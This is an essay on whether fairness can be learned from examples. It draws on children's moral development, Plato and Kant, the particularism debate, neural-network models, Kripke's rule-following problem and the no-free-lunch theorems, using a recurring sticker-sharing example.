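# Can fairness be learned from data? Moral judgement, children's experience and machine learning

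## The dispute and what "reduced to data" can mean

People apply a standard of fairness when they share things out, take turns, keep or break rules, and settle disputes. Small children appeal to it, and so do judges, tax officials and trade unions. Whether anyone could learn this standard from data is partly a question for philosophers, who ask what "fair" means and what makes its use correct, and partly one for psychologists, who study how children come to use the word. Computer scientists took up the question when they began to train machines on records of human decisions.

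Sceptics argue that calling something fair is a judgement, and that judging is not a kind of data-processing, so no number of examples could produce a verdict of fairness. Their opponents reply that children who shout "that's not fair!" had to learn to do so, and learned from experience, by sharing, quarrelling and hearing adults take sides.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) expressed a view close to the sceptic's in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the Church on artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote that the power of AI systems is "entirely tied to data processing" and that they "do not judge good and evil". Santa Clara University's *Do you think you understand AI consciousness*, which reprints the paragraph, mentions critics who wanted him to engage with the case for machine consciousness. The National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* observes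 that the letter offers no argument for its view. This matters because the same paragraph also says that AI systems lack bodies, feelings and relationships in which to mature, and a machine might fail to judge for one of those reasons rather than because it relies on data.

### Fair shares and fair procedures

Suppose three children, Ana, Ben and Cal, clear litter from a playground and receive 12 stickers to divide. Ana picked up 6 pieces, Ben 4 and Cal 2. The equal-split rule gives each child 4 stickers. The merit rule divides the stickers in proportion to the pieces each child picked up, which gives 6/4/2. On days when all three do the same work, both rules give 4/4/4, so a record of such days alone would fit either rule.

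Each rule can be defended. The usual defence of equal shares, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, is that everyone deserves equal respect and that equal goods are the best way to show it. The entry adds that strict equality is a family of principles, because someone must still decide how to measure the goods and over what period shares should be equal. Four stickers each is not an equal division if Ben's four are the shiny ones, and it may not be equal over the week if Cal got nothing on Monday.

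Ana can cite Aristotle in support of 6/4/2. He thought that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones, as Park (2026) recalls in *데이터는 있는 그대로 현실 아닌 측정 현실* (roughly, "Data are measured reality, not reality as it is"). But Cal can cite him too, because the three are equals as members of the class and unequals as collectors of litter, and Aristotle's formula does not settle which of those counts.

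Need is another ground for a larger share, and it can conflict with both rules. The Alan Turing Institute retells a story by the economist Amartya Sen in which three children claim one flute. Bob is so poor that he has no toys, Carla made the flute, and Anne's claim represents the utilitarian view that the flute should go where it does the most good. The children agree about the facts but still have to decide who should get the flute.

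Children seem able to move between such grounds. Malik (2020), in *The cruel exams algorithm has laid bare the unfairness at the heart of our schools*, describes an experiment in which psychologists Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson told young children about two boys, Dan and Mark, who had earned five erasers by cleaning their room. Most children wanted to throw the fifth eraser away so that the boys would get two each. When they heard that Dan had done more work, they were comfortable giving him three and Mark two. Malik concludes that the meaning of fairness changes with context. The children may equally have kept the same idea of fairness and applied it to a new fact about Dan.

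All of this concerns who ends up with what, but people also call procedures fair or unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates procedural from substantive justice. Procedural fairness includes taking turns, having rules that bind everyone, and hearing from each person with a stake. If Ana hands out the stickers without asking anybody, Ben may be content with his 4 stickers but still have a complaint about how she decided.

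Even the right rule needs a procedure. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, argues that general legal rules cannot guide conduct without a procedure for applying them to particular cases, because people know the facts and the law imperfectly, the rules are incomplete, and people are partial. The stickers raise all of these problems. Perhaps nobody watched Cal closely. The merit rule does not settle whether a torn crisp packet is one piece or two, and if Ana does the counting, she gains by counting her own pile generously. These problems explain the interest in second hearings, and O'Reilly's *The problem with building a “fair” system* suggests that the ability to appeal may be the most important part of a fair system.

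### What makes "fair" a normative concept

People use normative concepts to say what ought to be done or what is justified, and not only what happens. "Cal got 2 stickers" only reports what happened, while "Cal's share was unfair" implies that somebody had a reason to do otherwise, and perhaps has a reason to correct it now. *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics* traces the difference to the concepts that make up a thought: the thought that killing is wrong is normative because it contains the concept "wrong", not because it contains the concept "killing".

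The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* lists further features of norms. People can violate a norm, unlike the law of gravity. Norms influence people by giving them reasons. They usually depend on context, so a punch may be fine in a boxing match but not elsewhere. They also apply to anyone in equivalent circumstances, including the person who invokes them.

Of these, generality is the hardest to establish from what children say on the playground. O'Reilly contrasts the first-grader's "that's not fair", which may mean only "someone else has my favourite toy", with a statement about justice. If Cal shouts it when he gets 2 stickers but wouldn't object to Ben getting 2 for the same work, he has the word but perhaps not yet the concept, and we couldn't tell this from the shout alone.

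### Four claims in one phrase

Data are recorded or experienced cases, with or without a verdict attached, from which a person or machine can learn. For example, "Ana picked up 6 pieces of litter and got 4 stickers" is a case, and adding "she called it unfair" attaches a verdict. Park stresses that somebody always chooses what to record. A teacher who records how many pieces of litter were picked up, but not how many minutes the work took, has left something out. Learning from examples means forming a rule or skill from a finite set of such cases and applying it to new ones.

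Given those definitions, "fairness reduces to data" can express at least four claims, listed in the right-hand column below. Someone could accept one and reject the other three.

| Claim | What it asserts | A sentence for someone who holds only this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | People come to have the concept of fairness by learning from experience. | "Children get the idea of fairness from years of sharing, quarrelling and correction." |
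| Meaning | "Fair" names a pattern that one can describe without moral words. | "A fair division is simply one in which everybody gets the same amount." |
| Process | Judging something fair is computing an output from inputs. | "When Ana decides that a split is unfair, her brain is running a procedure on what she saw." |
| Warrant | Data about what people do or think are what make a fairness verdict correct. | "What makes a split fair in this class is that the class accepts it as fair." |

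Philosophers already keep most of these questions apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of metaethics treats how people learn moral facts, what moral claims mean and what justifies moral commitments as separate questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* has separate headings for the origins of moral judgement and the step from "is" to "ought".

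People have argued about the origin claim the longest. Nativists hold that moral concepts rest on inborn moral content, which develops without being learned from the environment. Empiricists hold that people acquire those concepts through general learning from experience.

Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate*, defends empiricism and finds the evidence for an innate morality unpersuasive. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes a difficulty for empiricism, which is that people do not perceive goodness or badness as they perceive red, so it is unclear how perception alone could supply such abstract concepts. Most current positions are mixed. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, point out that even nativist accounts now give cultural learning a role, and they describe a constructivist tradition in which children work out moral views for themselves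 rather than inheriting or copying them. They also report that children try to share resources fairly by their third birthday. Children that age could have learned to do so from experience with meals, toys and, often, siblings.

Someone can accept the meaning claim and still be a nativist. If "fair" just means "in equal amounts", people might be born with the idea. She can then reject the warrant claim too, because whether a split is equal depends on the stickers and not on anybody's opinion of them. She might add that seeing that the amounts are equal takes a conscious mind, and that computation alone does not amount to seeing.

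The usual case against the meaning claim starts from how hard "fair" is to define. Lee (2026), in *Baring the necessities*, declines to define fairness because he thinks people can find what is fair only in the details of a particular case, though they agree more readily about what is unfair. The legal scholar Bygrave (2025), in *Fairness as crowd-pleaser*, does offer a core meaning, which is that one must take every relevant interest into due account. He then follows the legal philosopher Julius Stone in holding that applying such a standard means deciding what justice requires in the case at hand, which takes more than facts and logic. Lee's point is a weaker objection to the meaning claim than it looks, because a pattern can exist even if it is far too intricate for anyone to write down in advance. Bygrave's objection is stronger, because "due" and "relevant" are themselves normative words,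 so a definition that uses them still relies on moral vocabulary.

Leo XIV's denial that AI systems judge belongs with the process claim, as does Park's remark that an algorithm does not judge but is a structure that puts judgements into effect. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, grants that human judgement has a nuance that machines lack, but explains it by quantity. People have 86 billion neurons with which to sense variations they cannot name, and today's AIs are toys by comparison. On his account the gap looks like one of scale, whereas Leo XIV sees a difference in kind. Neither position depends on where the concept of fairness came from, since a procedure for judging could come from natural selection or from a classroom. The process claim also does not imply the meaning claim, because a full description of Ana's procedure would predict which splits she calls fair,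 including the ones she gets wrong.

People reject the warrant claim outright more often than the others. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Our Principles*, written for a project that surveys its visitors about fairness, warns that survey data can never responsibly serve as the sole justification for an important moral or policy decision. Malik makes a similar complaint about the algorithm that produced British exam grades in 2020, arguing that statistics could not settle whether preventing grade inflation mattered more than rewarding pupils who did better than their schools' records predicted. One can agree with both and still take surveys seriously, because the verdicts of many experienced people might be evidence of fairness, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without causing it. The warrant claim is the stronger claim that fairness consists in those verdicts.

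A person can consistently hold that the class's acceptance makes a split fair and deny that "fair" means "accepted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* notes that most contemporary philosophers who think moral facts depend on minds do not explain moral concepts in terms of mental ones. And if what the class accepts follows no pattern that can be stated without the word "fair", then "fair" cannot be translated into non-moral words.

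### What the playground reply answers

The playground reply bears directly on the origin claim, but "they learned it from experience" means only that experience was necessary and leaves open whether it was enough. Many nativists about language, for example, accept that a child needs to hear a language in order to speak one. The child's experience is also richer than a file of cases, because Cal wanted the stickers, lost them, protested and got an answer.

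The reply bears indirectly on the process claim. If whatever is learned from cases is only data-processing and not judgement, and children learned fairness from cases, then children do not judge either, and neither do the adults they become. Few sceptics would accept that conclusion, and those who reject it cannot argue that machines fail to judge just because they learned from cases. They may still hold that machines fail to judge for some other reason, such as having nothing at stake.

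The warrant claim is further from being established. Children learn from teachers that 7 and 5 make 12, but the teachers' agreement doesn't make it true. Children also learn from experience that big children go first, but this regularity doesn't make the queue fair, because what people do doesn't determine what they ought to do.

As for the meaning claim, a child who has seen a few dozen divisions and can then sort new ones into fair and unfair as her elders would has clearly learned something. It might be a pattern in the shares and the work, which an observer could record in numbers. She might equally have learned that her elders use the word "fair" to demand, excuse and object, in which case a description of the shares alone would leave out part of what she learned.

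## Whether examples can teach what "fair" means

Some philosophers would deny that a child could learn the concept of fairness from seeing how things are divided. Plato and Kant both argued that nobody can recognise an example of a standard without already having the standard. A more recent argument, drawing on John McDowell, is that fair divisions may have nothing in common except being fair, which would leave the child no other shared feature to learn from.

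### Whether the standard must come first

In Plato's *Phaedo*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1914, Socrates asks how people know what equality is. Two sticks can look equal to one person and unequal to another, while equality itself never looks unequal, so he takes equality to be something over and above the equal things that people see. He adds that people who compare such things think, "All these things are aiming to be like equality but fall short." His argument then runs as follows:

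1. Nobody can notice that a thing falls short of a standard without already knowing the standard.
2. People notice, through their senses, that equal sticks fall short of equality.
3. So they must have known equality before they first saw equal things.
4. They have had their senses since birth, so they must have known equality before birth.

Socrates applies the same reasoning to goodness and justice. If he is right, sharing stickers can only remind children of a standard they had all along.

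The premise that noticing a shortfall takes prior knowledge of the standard is doubtful. Suppose Ben thinks that two piles of stickers are equal, counts them, and finds 11 in one and 12 in the other. He discovered the shortfall by checking his first impression against a count. A Platonist will say that he still needed some idea of equality to understand the result. Perhaps he did, but he could have learned that much by matching stickers one to one. He may then arrive at the idea of perfect equality by imagining such checks continuing until they find nothing more to correct.

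Other people can also notice Cal's mistakes for him. The University of Vermont's *Phaedo 74a-76e*, a set of teaching notes, points out that Socrates never considers whether people might get such ideas from others. At two, Cal might call any split "fair" if it gives him the most. An adult says "no, Ben has less than you" and moves a sticker over to Ben. Cal doesn't have to judge that he misused the word, because the adult has done so. He only has to register the correction and care enough to change. After many corrections he can find fault with splits himself, and by then he has a standard. So Plato's premise may be true of a mature judge but not of a beginner.

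The adult could have learned her standard from other adults even if nobody had the finished standard at the start. People with rough habits of sharing could have corrected each other's worst lapses, and their children could have refined the result, much as English acquired a grammar without anyone knowing it beforehand. This answers a defender of Plato who argues that somebody must originally have had the standard without a teacher. A better objection is that Cal has to interpret the correction correctly. What he has heard is consistent with "fair" meaning "whatever split the adults stop at", and Saul Kripke's problem about following rules is an extreme version of this worry. Cal must therefore already tend to generalise in one way and not another, but that tendency is much less than a concept of fairness.

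Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, 4:408) that before we accept any example as a model of morality, we must judge by moral principles whether it deserves to be one. Even Jesus in the Gospels has to be compared with our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as perfect. Someone who can make that comparison already has the principle, so examples cannot be the source of the concept of morality. For Kant, examples can only encourage us, by showing that people can do what morality demands.

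Kant's argument fails as an account of how pupils learn, for the same reason as Plato's. A teacher who presents Monday's 4/4/4 split as fair has already judged it, and the pupils can learn from her choice without being able to make it themselves. Kant's argument is stronger on the authority of examples. When a pupil asks why Monday's split deserves copying, "because the teacher picked it" doesn't answer him. Kant opens the *Critique of Pure Reason* by granting that all knowledge begins with experience but denying that it all arises from experience, so he need not deny that the pupil learned about fairness in a classroom. Read this way, the passage in the *Groundwork* counts against the warrant claim but not the origin claim.

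### Shapelessness and the outsider

Correction can only work if there is something for the child to get right. Shapelessness is the thesis that the things a moral word applies to share no feature that anyone can state in non-moral terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, illustrates it with "wrong". Killing, lying and harming can all be wrong, but on this view no non-moral property, such as reducing happiness, belongs to all wrong actions. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes a similar example from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. Little sees no way to say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty.

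Fair divisions look just as varied. A teacher might fairly split 12 stickers 4/4/4 after equal work or 6/4/2 after unequal work, or give all 12 to Cal because somebody stole his last week. Saying that the children got what they were due in each case brings back a moral word, as Bygrave's definition did.

McDowell starts from a point that most moral philosophers accept and call supervenience: two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If Monday's split was fair and Tuesday's wasn't, something else about them must have differed too. He argues that this does not guarantee a pattern. However many fair divisions one lists in non-moral terms, those terms may give no way of grouping just those divisions together. Turned into an argument against learning from cases, the reasoning goes like this:

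1. An outsider, who does not share a community's evaluative outlook, has only non-moral descriptions of past cases and a record of which ones people called fair.
2. Under those descriptions, the fair cases have nothing in common that sets them apart from the unfair ones.
3. So the outsider cannot tell which new cases people will call fair.

*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) argues in the opposite direction, from an outsider's failure to apply a term as insiders do to the term's shapelessness, meaning that no non-moral classification matches its use. If one did, an outsider could learn to mimic the insiders without ever engaging with their evaluations, which Roberts finds implausible. But this is a prediction about what a learner can do, and large models trained on people's verdicts offer one way to test it.

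Roberts also explains why the issue matters for what philosophers call "thick" words, such as "fair", which seem both to describe and to evaluate, unlike "thin" words such as "good" and "wrong". Some hope to separate the descriptive part of a thick word from the evaluative part. On the simplest proposal, an act is tactful if and only if it has some non-evaluative feature T and is good because it has T. An outsider could then learn to spot T without sharing the approval. If this worked for "fair", anyone with a good enough record of cases could learn most of the word's meaning. Roberts argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be separated in this way must accept shapelessness.

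McDowell claims less than the argument about the outsider needs. He holds only that there may be no non-moral pattern, and Väyrynen reads him as removing a prejudice rather than proving that no pattern exists. Väyrynen also separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that the meaning of "fair" contains no non-moral pattern, so someone could understand the word perfectly without knowing of any. The strong thesis is that the things that really are fair follow no such pattern, however long anyone studies them. The argument about the outsider needs the strong thesis, because a learner can use a pattern even if it isn't part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong thesis in the literature.

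### The argument from learnability

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue directly against ethical particularism. They begin with how non-moral facts change moral verdicts. Someone hears that an action broke a promise and thinks it wrong. She then hears that breaking the promise saved a life, and thinks it right. When she hears that many more people died as a result, she returns to her first verdict.

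The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument in symbols for the word "right", and one can do the same for "fair". Let N1 be a complete non-moral description of one fair division, N2 a complete description of another, and so on for every possible fair division. By supervenience, any division that matches N1 exactly is fair, and so is any that matches N2. If N stands for "N1 or N2 or N3 ...", it follows that

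(x)(Nx → Fx)

which reads: for every division x, if x is N then x is fair. Someone who believes in shapelessness can accept this formula, since it may summarise nothing more than an endless list. The dispute is over whether N1, N2, N3 and the rest have something in common, in which case Jackson, Pettit and Smith call the formula "shaped". They argue that it must be, because otherwise nobody could have learned the word:

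1. People are competent with "fair", in that they can apply it correctly to divisions they have never met before.
2. They learned the word from a finite number of divisions, while the possible fair divisions have no limit.
3. The best explanation of their competence is that they latched on to something that fair divisions have in common.
4. So fair divisions do have something in common, and the shapelessness thesis is false.

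The common element need not be simple. Wittgenstein thought that games have no feature in common and only resemble each other in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if some games share one feature, some share another and the rest share a third, then every game has the first feature, the second or the third. Likewise, every fair division might be equal after equal work, proportional after unequal work, or tilted towards whoever has least. Tsu distinguishes this either-or pattern from a trivial one. "It is either this game or that game or that other game" is also true of every game, but it only repeats the list and would not help anyone decide whether something new is a game.

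The weakest step in the argument is from competence with a word to a pattern in *non-moral* terms. People who can apply "fair" to new cases have plainly recognised something, but McDowell can reply that they recognised fairness itself, which one sees only from within the practice. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore add that a word applies to things because of how those things are. People who oppose contraception as unnatural, for example, have to explain why they don't oppose spectacles. If the things called "fair" shared no non-moral pattern, nobody could give that kind of explanation for calling one thing fair and another unfair.

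Tsu answers with the example of jade. Jadeite and nephrite have different structures and chemical compositions, but people consistently apply the word "jade" to both and to nothing else. He adds that calling things similar or dissimilar "underneath" means nothing until someone says how to measure similarity. He is right about the measure, but the example supports his case less than he thinks, because an outsider who knows that jade is either jadeite or nephrite can classify every new stone correctly. Tsu regards that disjunction as trivial because it would not give moral theorists the sort of principle they want. That may well be true, but for the question of learning, it matters only whether a learner could use the disjunction.

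### What particularists reply

Most defenders of shapelessness are particularists, who hold that an act's features in its particular context, rather than moral principles, determine whether it is right. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, supports the view with what he calls the holism of reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it in one setting, a reason not to make it in another, and no reason either way in a third.

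Dancy denies that grasping a common element best explains competence. He relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who argued that people learn most concepts through a prototype, meaning a set of features that typical members have and others may lack. Her subjects identified robins as birds faster than they did penguins. Tsu thinks that this finding counts against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, whose account treats typical and untypical cases alike. On the prototype theory, people classify the penguin as a bird because it has enough of the typical features, and Dancy suggests that they recognise unusual right actions in the same way. An equal split after equal work would be a typical case of fairness, like the robin, and giving all 12 stickers to the boy whose stickers somebody stole would be closer to the penguin.

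The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts whether "right" really resembles "bird" in this respect. Even if it does, "has enough of the typical features" is itself something that all members have in common. One can write it as a score. Give each typical feature f1, f2, ..., fn a weight w1, w2, ..., wn, and call a division fair when

w1f1 + w2f2 + ... + wnfn ≥ t

for some threshold t. No single feature has to be present in every fair division. If all the features are non-moral, though, an outsider could in principle work out the weights and the threshold from enough cases. Dancy has then shown that learners can manage without a shared feature, which falls short of showing that they can manage without a describable pattern.

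He could answer that holism rules out fixed weights, since equal shares might count towards fairness in one case and against it in another. But a more complicated formula can let the weight of one feature depend on which others are present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics of particularism have argued more generally that reasons may shift with context in ways that someone could still codify.

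John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests another account of competence. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. She has learned a generalisation and a sense of when to drop it. "Equal shares are fair" would be a generalisation of this kind. Ana drops it when she learns that Cal did less work, and perhaps picks it up again when she learns that Cal had a broken arm. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot adopt this account, because they need a pattern common to all fair cases and some fair cases do not fit the generalisation.

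The answer then depends on whether the exceptions are finite. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on the generalist side, argue that skill with such generalisations is possible only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, and a finite number of others can defeat them, in regular ways. If they are right, the defaults and their exceptions form a pattern. Their critics reply that this assumes too much skill. People may handle familiar kinds of case well but fail in entirely new ones, and if so their competence doesn't prove that the pattern covers every case. This seems the most damaging reply to the learnability argument, because it questions the premise that people can apply "fair" correctly to cases of every sort. It also leaves a great deal for children to learn. As Smith (2006) observes in *Particularism, Perception and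 Judgement*, Dancy himself allows that knowledge of particular cases can equip someone to deal with new ones, with principles serving as reminders of what can matter.

Jay Garfield raises a different objection: if the common element is enormously complex, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how anyone learns it, and if it is simple, somebody should have stated it by now. The second point is reasonable. In the first, Garfield asks for a learning mechanism but does not show that none exists. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

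McDowell explains competence with a moral concept as sharing a form of life, which means finding the same things outrageous, funny or worth forgiving. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents, which a Chinese observer recognises as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, see what they have in common, and still have no idea why anyone calls them pious. That is believable, but she could at least predict that people would call the next dance pious. She would go wrong over a quite different pious act, such as turning down a job abroad. It is much less clear that she would still go wrong after seeing a thousand varied examples, and Tsu notes that McDowell's view allows for a pattern she could find.

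### Other words with the same difficulty

Väyrynen takes no side on whether shapelessness is true, but he argues that it has nothing in particular to do with evaluation. The usual evidence for it is that moral words "outrun" non-moral descriptions, so that someone given a list of cruel acts in neutral terms cannot reliably tell which further acts are cruel. But much the same is true of "painful" if one describes the cases without the idea of pain. It may also be true of some terms in biology. Removing a gene sometimes leaves an animal's development unchanged because other genes do the same job, so biologists may be unable to define the structures they study by their underlying molecules. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to analyse even "horse" and "red".

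Children learn "horse" and "painful" from examples, even though no neutral description captures either word. This shapelessness therefore doesn't support a sceptic who thinks that fairness in particular can't be learned from examples. McDowell might accept the comparison, since he thinks that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire in training. Someone could object that a child who learns "painful" has felt pain, and that perhaps a learner who never wanted a sticker would lack a comparable experience for learning "fair". But they would then be arguing about which experiences the learner needs, and so conceding that experience can teach the word.

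### Prototypes in neural networks

Paul Churchland offered the kind of mechanism that Garfield asks for. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) and later work, he modelled human learning on artificial neural networks. Such a network receives each case as a list of numbers, passes the numbers through layers of simple connected units, and produces a verdict. When the verdict is wrong, training slightly adjusts the connection strengths. After many rounds, cases that should get the same verdict produce similar activity in the middle layer. If we picture each pattern as a point in a space, the cases form clusters, each with a prototype near its centre, and the network classifies a new case by where its point falls.

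Churchland thought that children acquire moral perception in roughly this way. In one of his examples, young children come to see a distribution of cookies or candies as fair or unfair, and learn to complain about the unfair ones. He agrees with Jackson, Pettit and Smith that learners find a real pattern, but he rejects the further assumption that the pattern must amount to a rule somebody could state. Even a small network can separate cases along a boundary too intricate to put into words, and it can handle a feature that counts in favour in one context and against in another.

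Andy Clark accepts much of this picture of the mind but objected that it neglects what stated rules are for. In *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving* (1996), he agreed that a maxim such as "share equally" is a poor summary of what a skilled person knows. But people also need words to settle things with others whose experience has given them different prototypes. When Ana and Cal disagree about the stickers, Ana can say "whoever did more should get more", and Cal then knows which feature of the case she has in mind and has a claim he can dispute. Clark therefore leaves the account of individual learning mostly unchallenged, but denies that prototypes are enough for moral competence among several people. Kellogg makes a related proposal with examples from law in *Moral Dilemmas, Ethical Particularism, and Dewey's Continuum of Normative Inquiry*, treating particular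 verdicts and general rules as stages of one inquiry rather than rival accounts of moral knowledge.

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn morality without principles. Marcello Guarini tested this idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006) by training small networks on brief descriptions of one person killing another or letting another die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The networks then classified new cases without having been given any principles. Guarini concluded that some worthwhile classification may be possible without explicit principles. But he argued that moral principles best explain reclassification, in which someone compares two cases, notices that she has treated them differently for no good reason, and changes her mind about one.

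These networks are weak evidence against shapelessness. The cases were few and all of one kind, and Guarini had already decided which features to record, such as the agent's motive and the consequences. Choosing those features took some moral judgement before the training started. But Dancy needed the networks to show only that a learner can extend moral verdicts to new cases without a stated rule, and they do show that.

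### What is left of the meaning claim

The simplest version of the meaning claim, that "fair" just means "in equal amounts", is implausible, since competent speakers call a 6/4/2 split fair when the work was unequal. Churchland's picture suggests a more defensible version, in which fair divisions follow a non-moral pattern that could be written down only as a very long set of numbers. Nothing in McDowell or Tsu rules out such a pattern. But finding it would be a discovery about which divisions are fair, much as chemists discovered what water is made of. Someone could understand the word "fair" perfectly without knowing the pattern, so the weak shapelessness thesis would remain true.

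According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Väyrynen has argued elsewhere that the evaluation people hear in thick words comes from how people use those words in conversation. "Lewd" might literally mean little more than "sexually explicit", and convey disapproval because mostly disapproving people choose it. If "fair" worked the same way, its literal meaning could be descriptive. But "fair" seems a less promising candidate than "lewd". People who call a division fair are usually offering that as a justification for it, and it is hard to see what they would be describing without the justification.

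A description of the pattern might also leave out what makes it matter. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that tin openers are physical objects although physics has no category for them, and allow that reasons might likewise be descriptive facts whose grouping makes no sense in descriptive terms. They then argue that the pattern is a side issue, because even if someone found a perfect descriptive pattern in people's reasons, the fact that these things *are* reasons would not be a descriptive fact. Ana could learn from a complete specification of fair divisions which splits count as fair, and still ask why she should make one.

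A learner might also find the pattern in what people call fair rather than in what is fair. Väyrynen notes that competent speakers can be wrong about which things a moral word applies to, and that arguments about outsiders and insiders tend to assume that the insiders are right. If the biggest children in a class always chose first and everyone called this fair, a child or a network that learned from the class could learn its use of the word perfectly and might still be wrong about what is fair.

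## What a learner must add to the examples

Every learner, like Cal when an adult corrects him, has to generalise from a finite set of cases, and the cases alone don't determine how. Nativists and empiricists can agree on this, but they disagree about whether what the learner adds has to be moral.

### Many rules fit one record

Saul Kripke's best-known example, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is about addition. Suppose that Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

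x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. Her past sums don't count against the suggestion, because plus and quus give the same answer to all of them. She may reply that she learned to add by pushing two heaps together and counting the result. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant something that gives the same results as counting for small heaps but not for larger ones.

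Kripke asks what makes it true that Ana meant plus, and his sceptic claims that even a complete record of her behaviour and thoughts would not settle it. Cal has the more modest problem of working out which rule other people are following, and ordinary probability theory shows how a record can fail to help him.

Let D be a record of days on which all three children did equal work and got 4/4/4. Let E be the equal-split rule and M the merit rule. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, gives

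P(E | D) / P(M | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | M)] × [P(E) / P(M)]

The last fraction is how much more likely Cal thought E was than M before he saw anything. The middle fraction compares how well the two rules predict the record. It equals 1 because both rules predict 4/4/4 with certainty on every such day. If Cal started out thinking the equal-split rule was three times as likely as the merit rule, he should still think so after a thousand such days.

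A single day of unequal work would decide between these two rules. But if the class divides the stickers 6/4/2 that day and has never had 57 to share, its record also fits the rule "follow merit until there are 57 stickers to share, then give them all to the tallest child". If it later shares out 57 by merit, the same rule with 58 in place of 57 still fits. New cases can eliminate any given rival, but they always leave others. No child takes the rule about the tallest seriously, even though the examples don't rule it out.

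None of this makes fairness harder to learn than arithmetic. On the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, we say Ana means plus when her answers agree with other people's often enough for them to trust her with sums. He adds that this does not make the community's answers true by definition. Someone who takes the same view of "fair" therefore has no reason yet to accept the warrant claim.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

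Computer scientists reached a similar result when they tried to build machines that generalise. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without any biases cannot learn. He defined a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the observed cases. Such a bias, now usually called an inductive bias, need not be a prejudice or even a mistake.

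Suppose we describe a division of stickers by three yes-or-no facts: whether the work was equal, whether the shares were equal, and whether everybody had a say beforehand. These facts combine in eight ways. If a teacher has labelled six of the combinations "fair" or "unfair", there are four ways to label the other two, all consistent with the teacher's labels. The seventh combination is fair in two of them and unfair in the other two, and the same is true of the eighth. A learner who gives all four equal weight therefore has no basis for choosing a label for either combination, and can only repeat the six he was given.

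Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) uses an example with the same structure, about whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, to explain a theorem that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Whatever the learner guesses about the two remaining combinations, he gets both right under one of the four labellings, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last, so his average is 50 per cent. The theorem extends this to every method of learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) states that every learner is exactly 50 per cent accurate on unseen cases, averaged over all problems with two possible answers. A learner who expects the opposite of whatever has happened so far therefore does as well, on average, as a sensible one.

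Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average counts every possible labelling as equally likely, which amounts to assuming a random world in which nobody could learn anything. They see no reason to assume this. They accept a weaker result that doesn't need that assumption, which is that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such method does well. How well a method does depends on how closely its biases match the problems it is applied to, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for that match.

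The theorem covers only procedures that fix one conclusion for each set of data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that everyday human reasoning may not work like that, so the theorem may not apply to children. But the example of the eight combinations still applies to them. If Cal calls the seventh combination fair, something other than the six verdicts must have led him to choose "fair" over "unfair", whether or not he followed such a procedure.

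Many standard algorithms take their bias as an explicit second input. A programmer supplies a set of candidate rules along with the data, and the algorithm picks the candidate that fits the data best. A programmer who offers only the equal-split and merit rules has excluded all other rules before the algorithm processes any data about stickers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that such algorithms can be justified relative to the candidates, which seems right, but somebody still has to choose the candidates.

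### Simplicity as a bias

Some biases, such as a preference for simpler rules, have no moral content. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a learner who gives simpler rules a higher prior probability beats chance on average if simple patterns really are more likely. This preference also explains why nobody considers the rule about 57 stickers and the tallest child.

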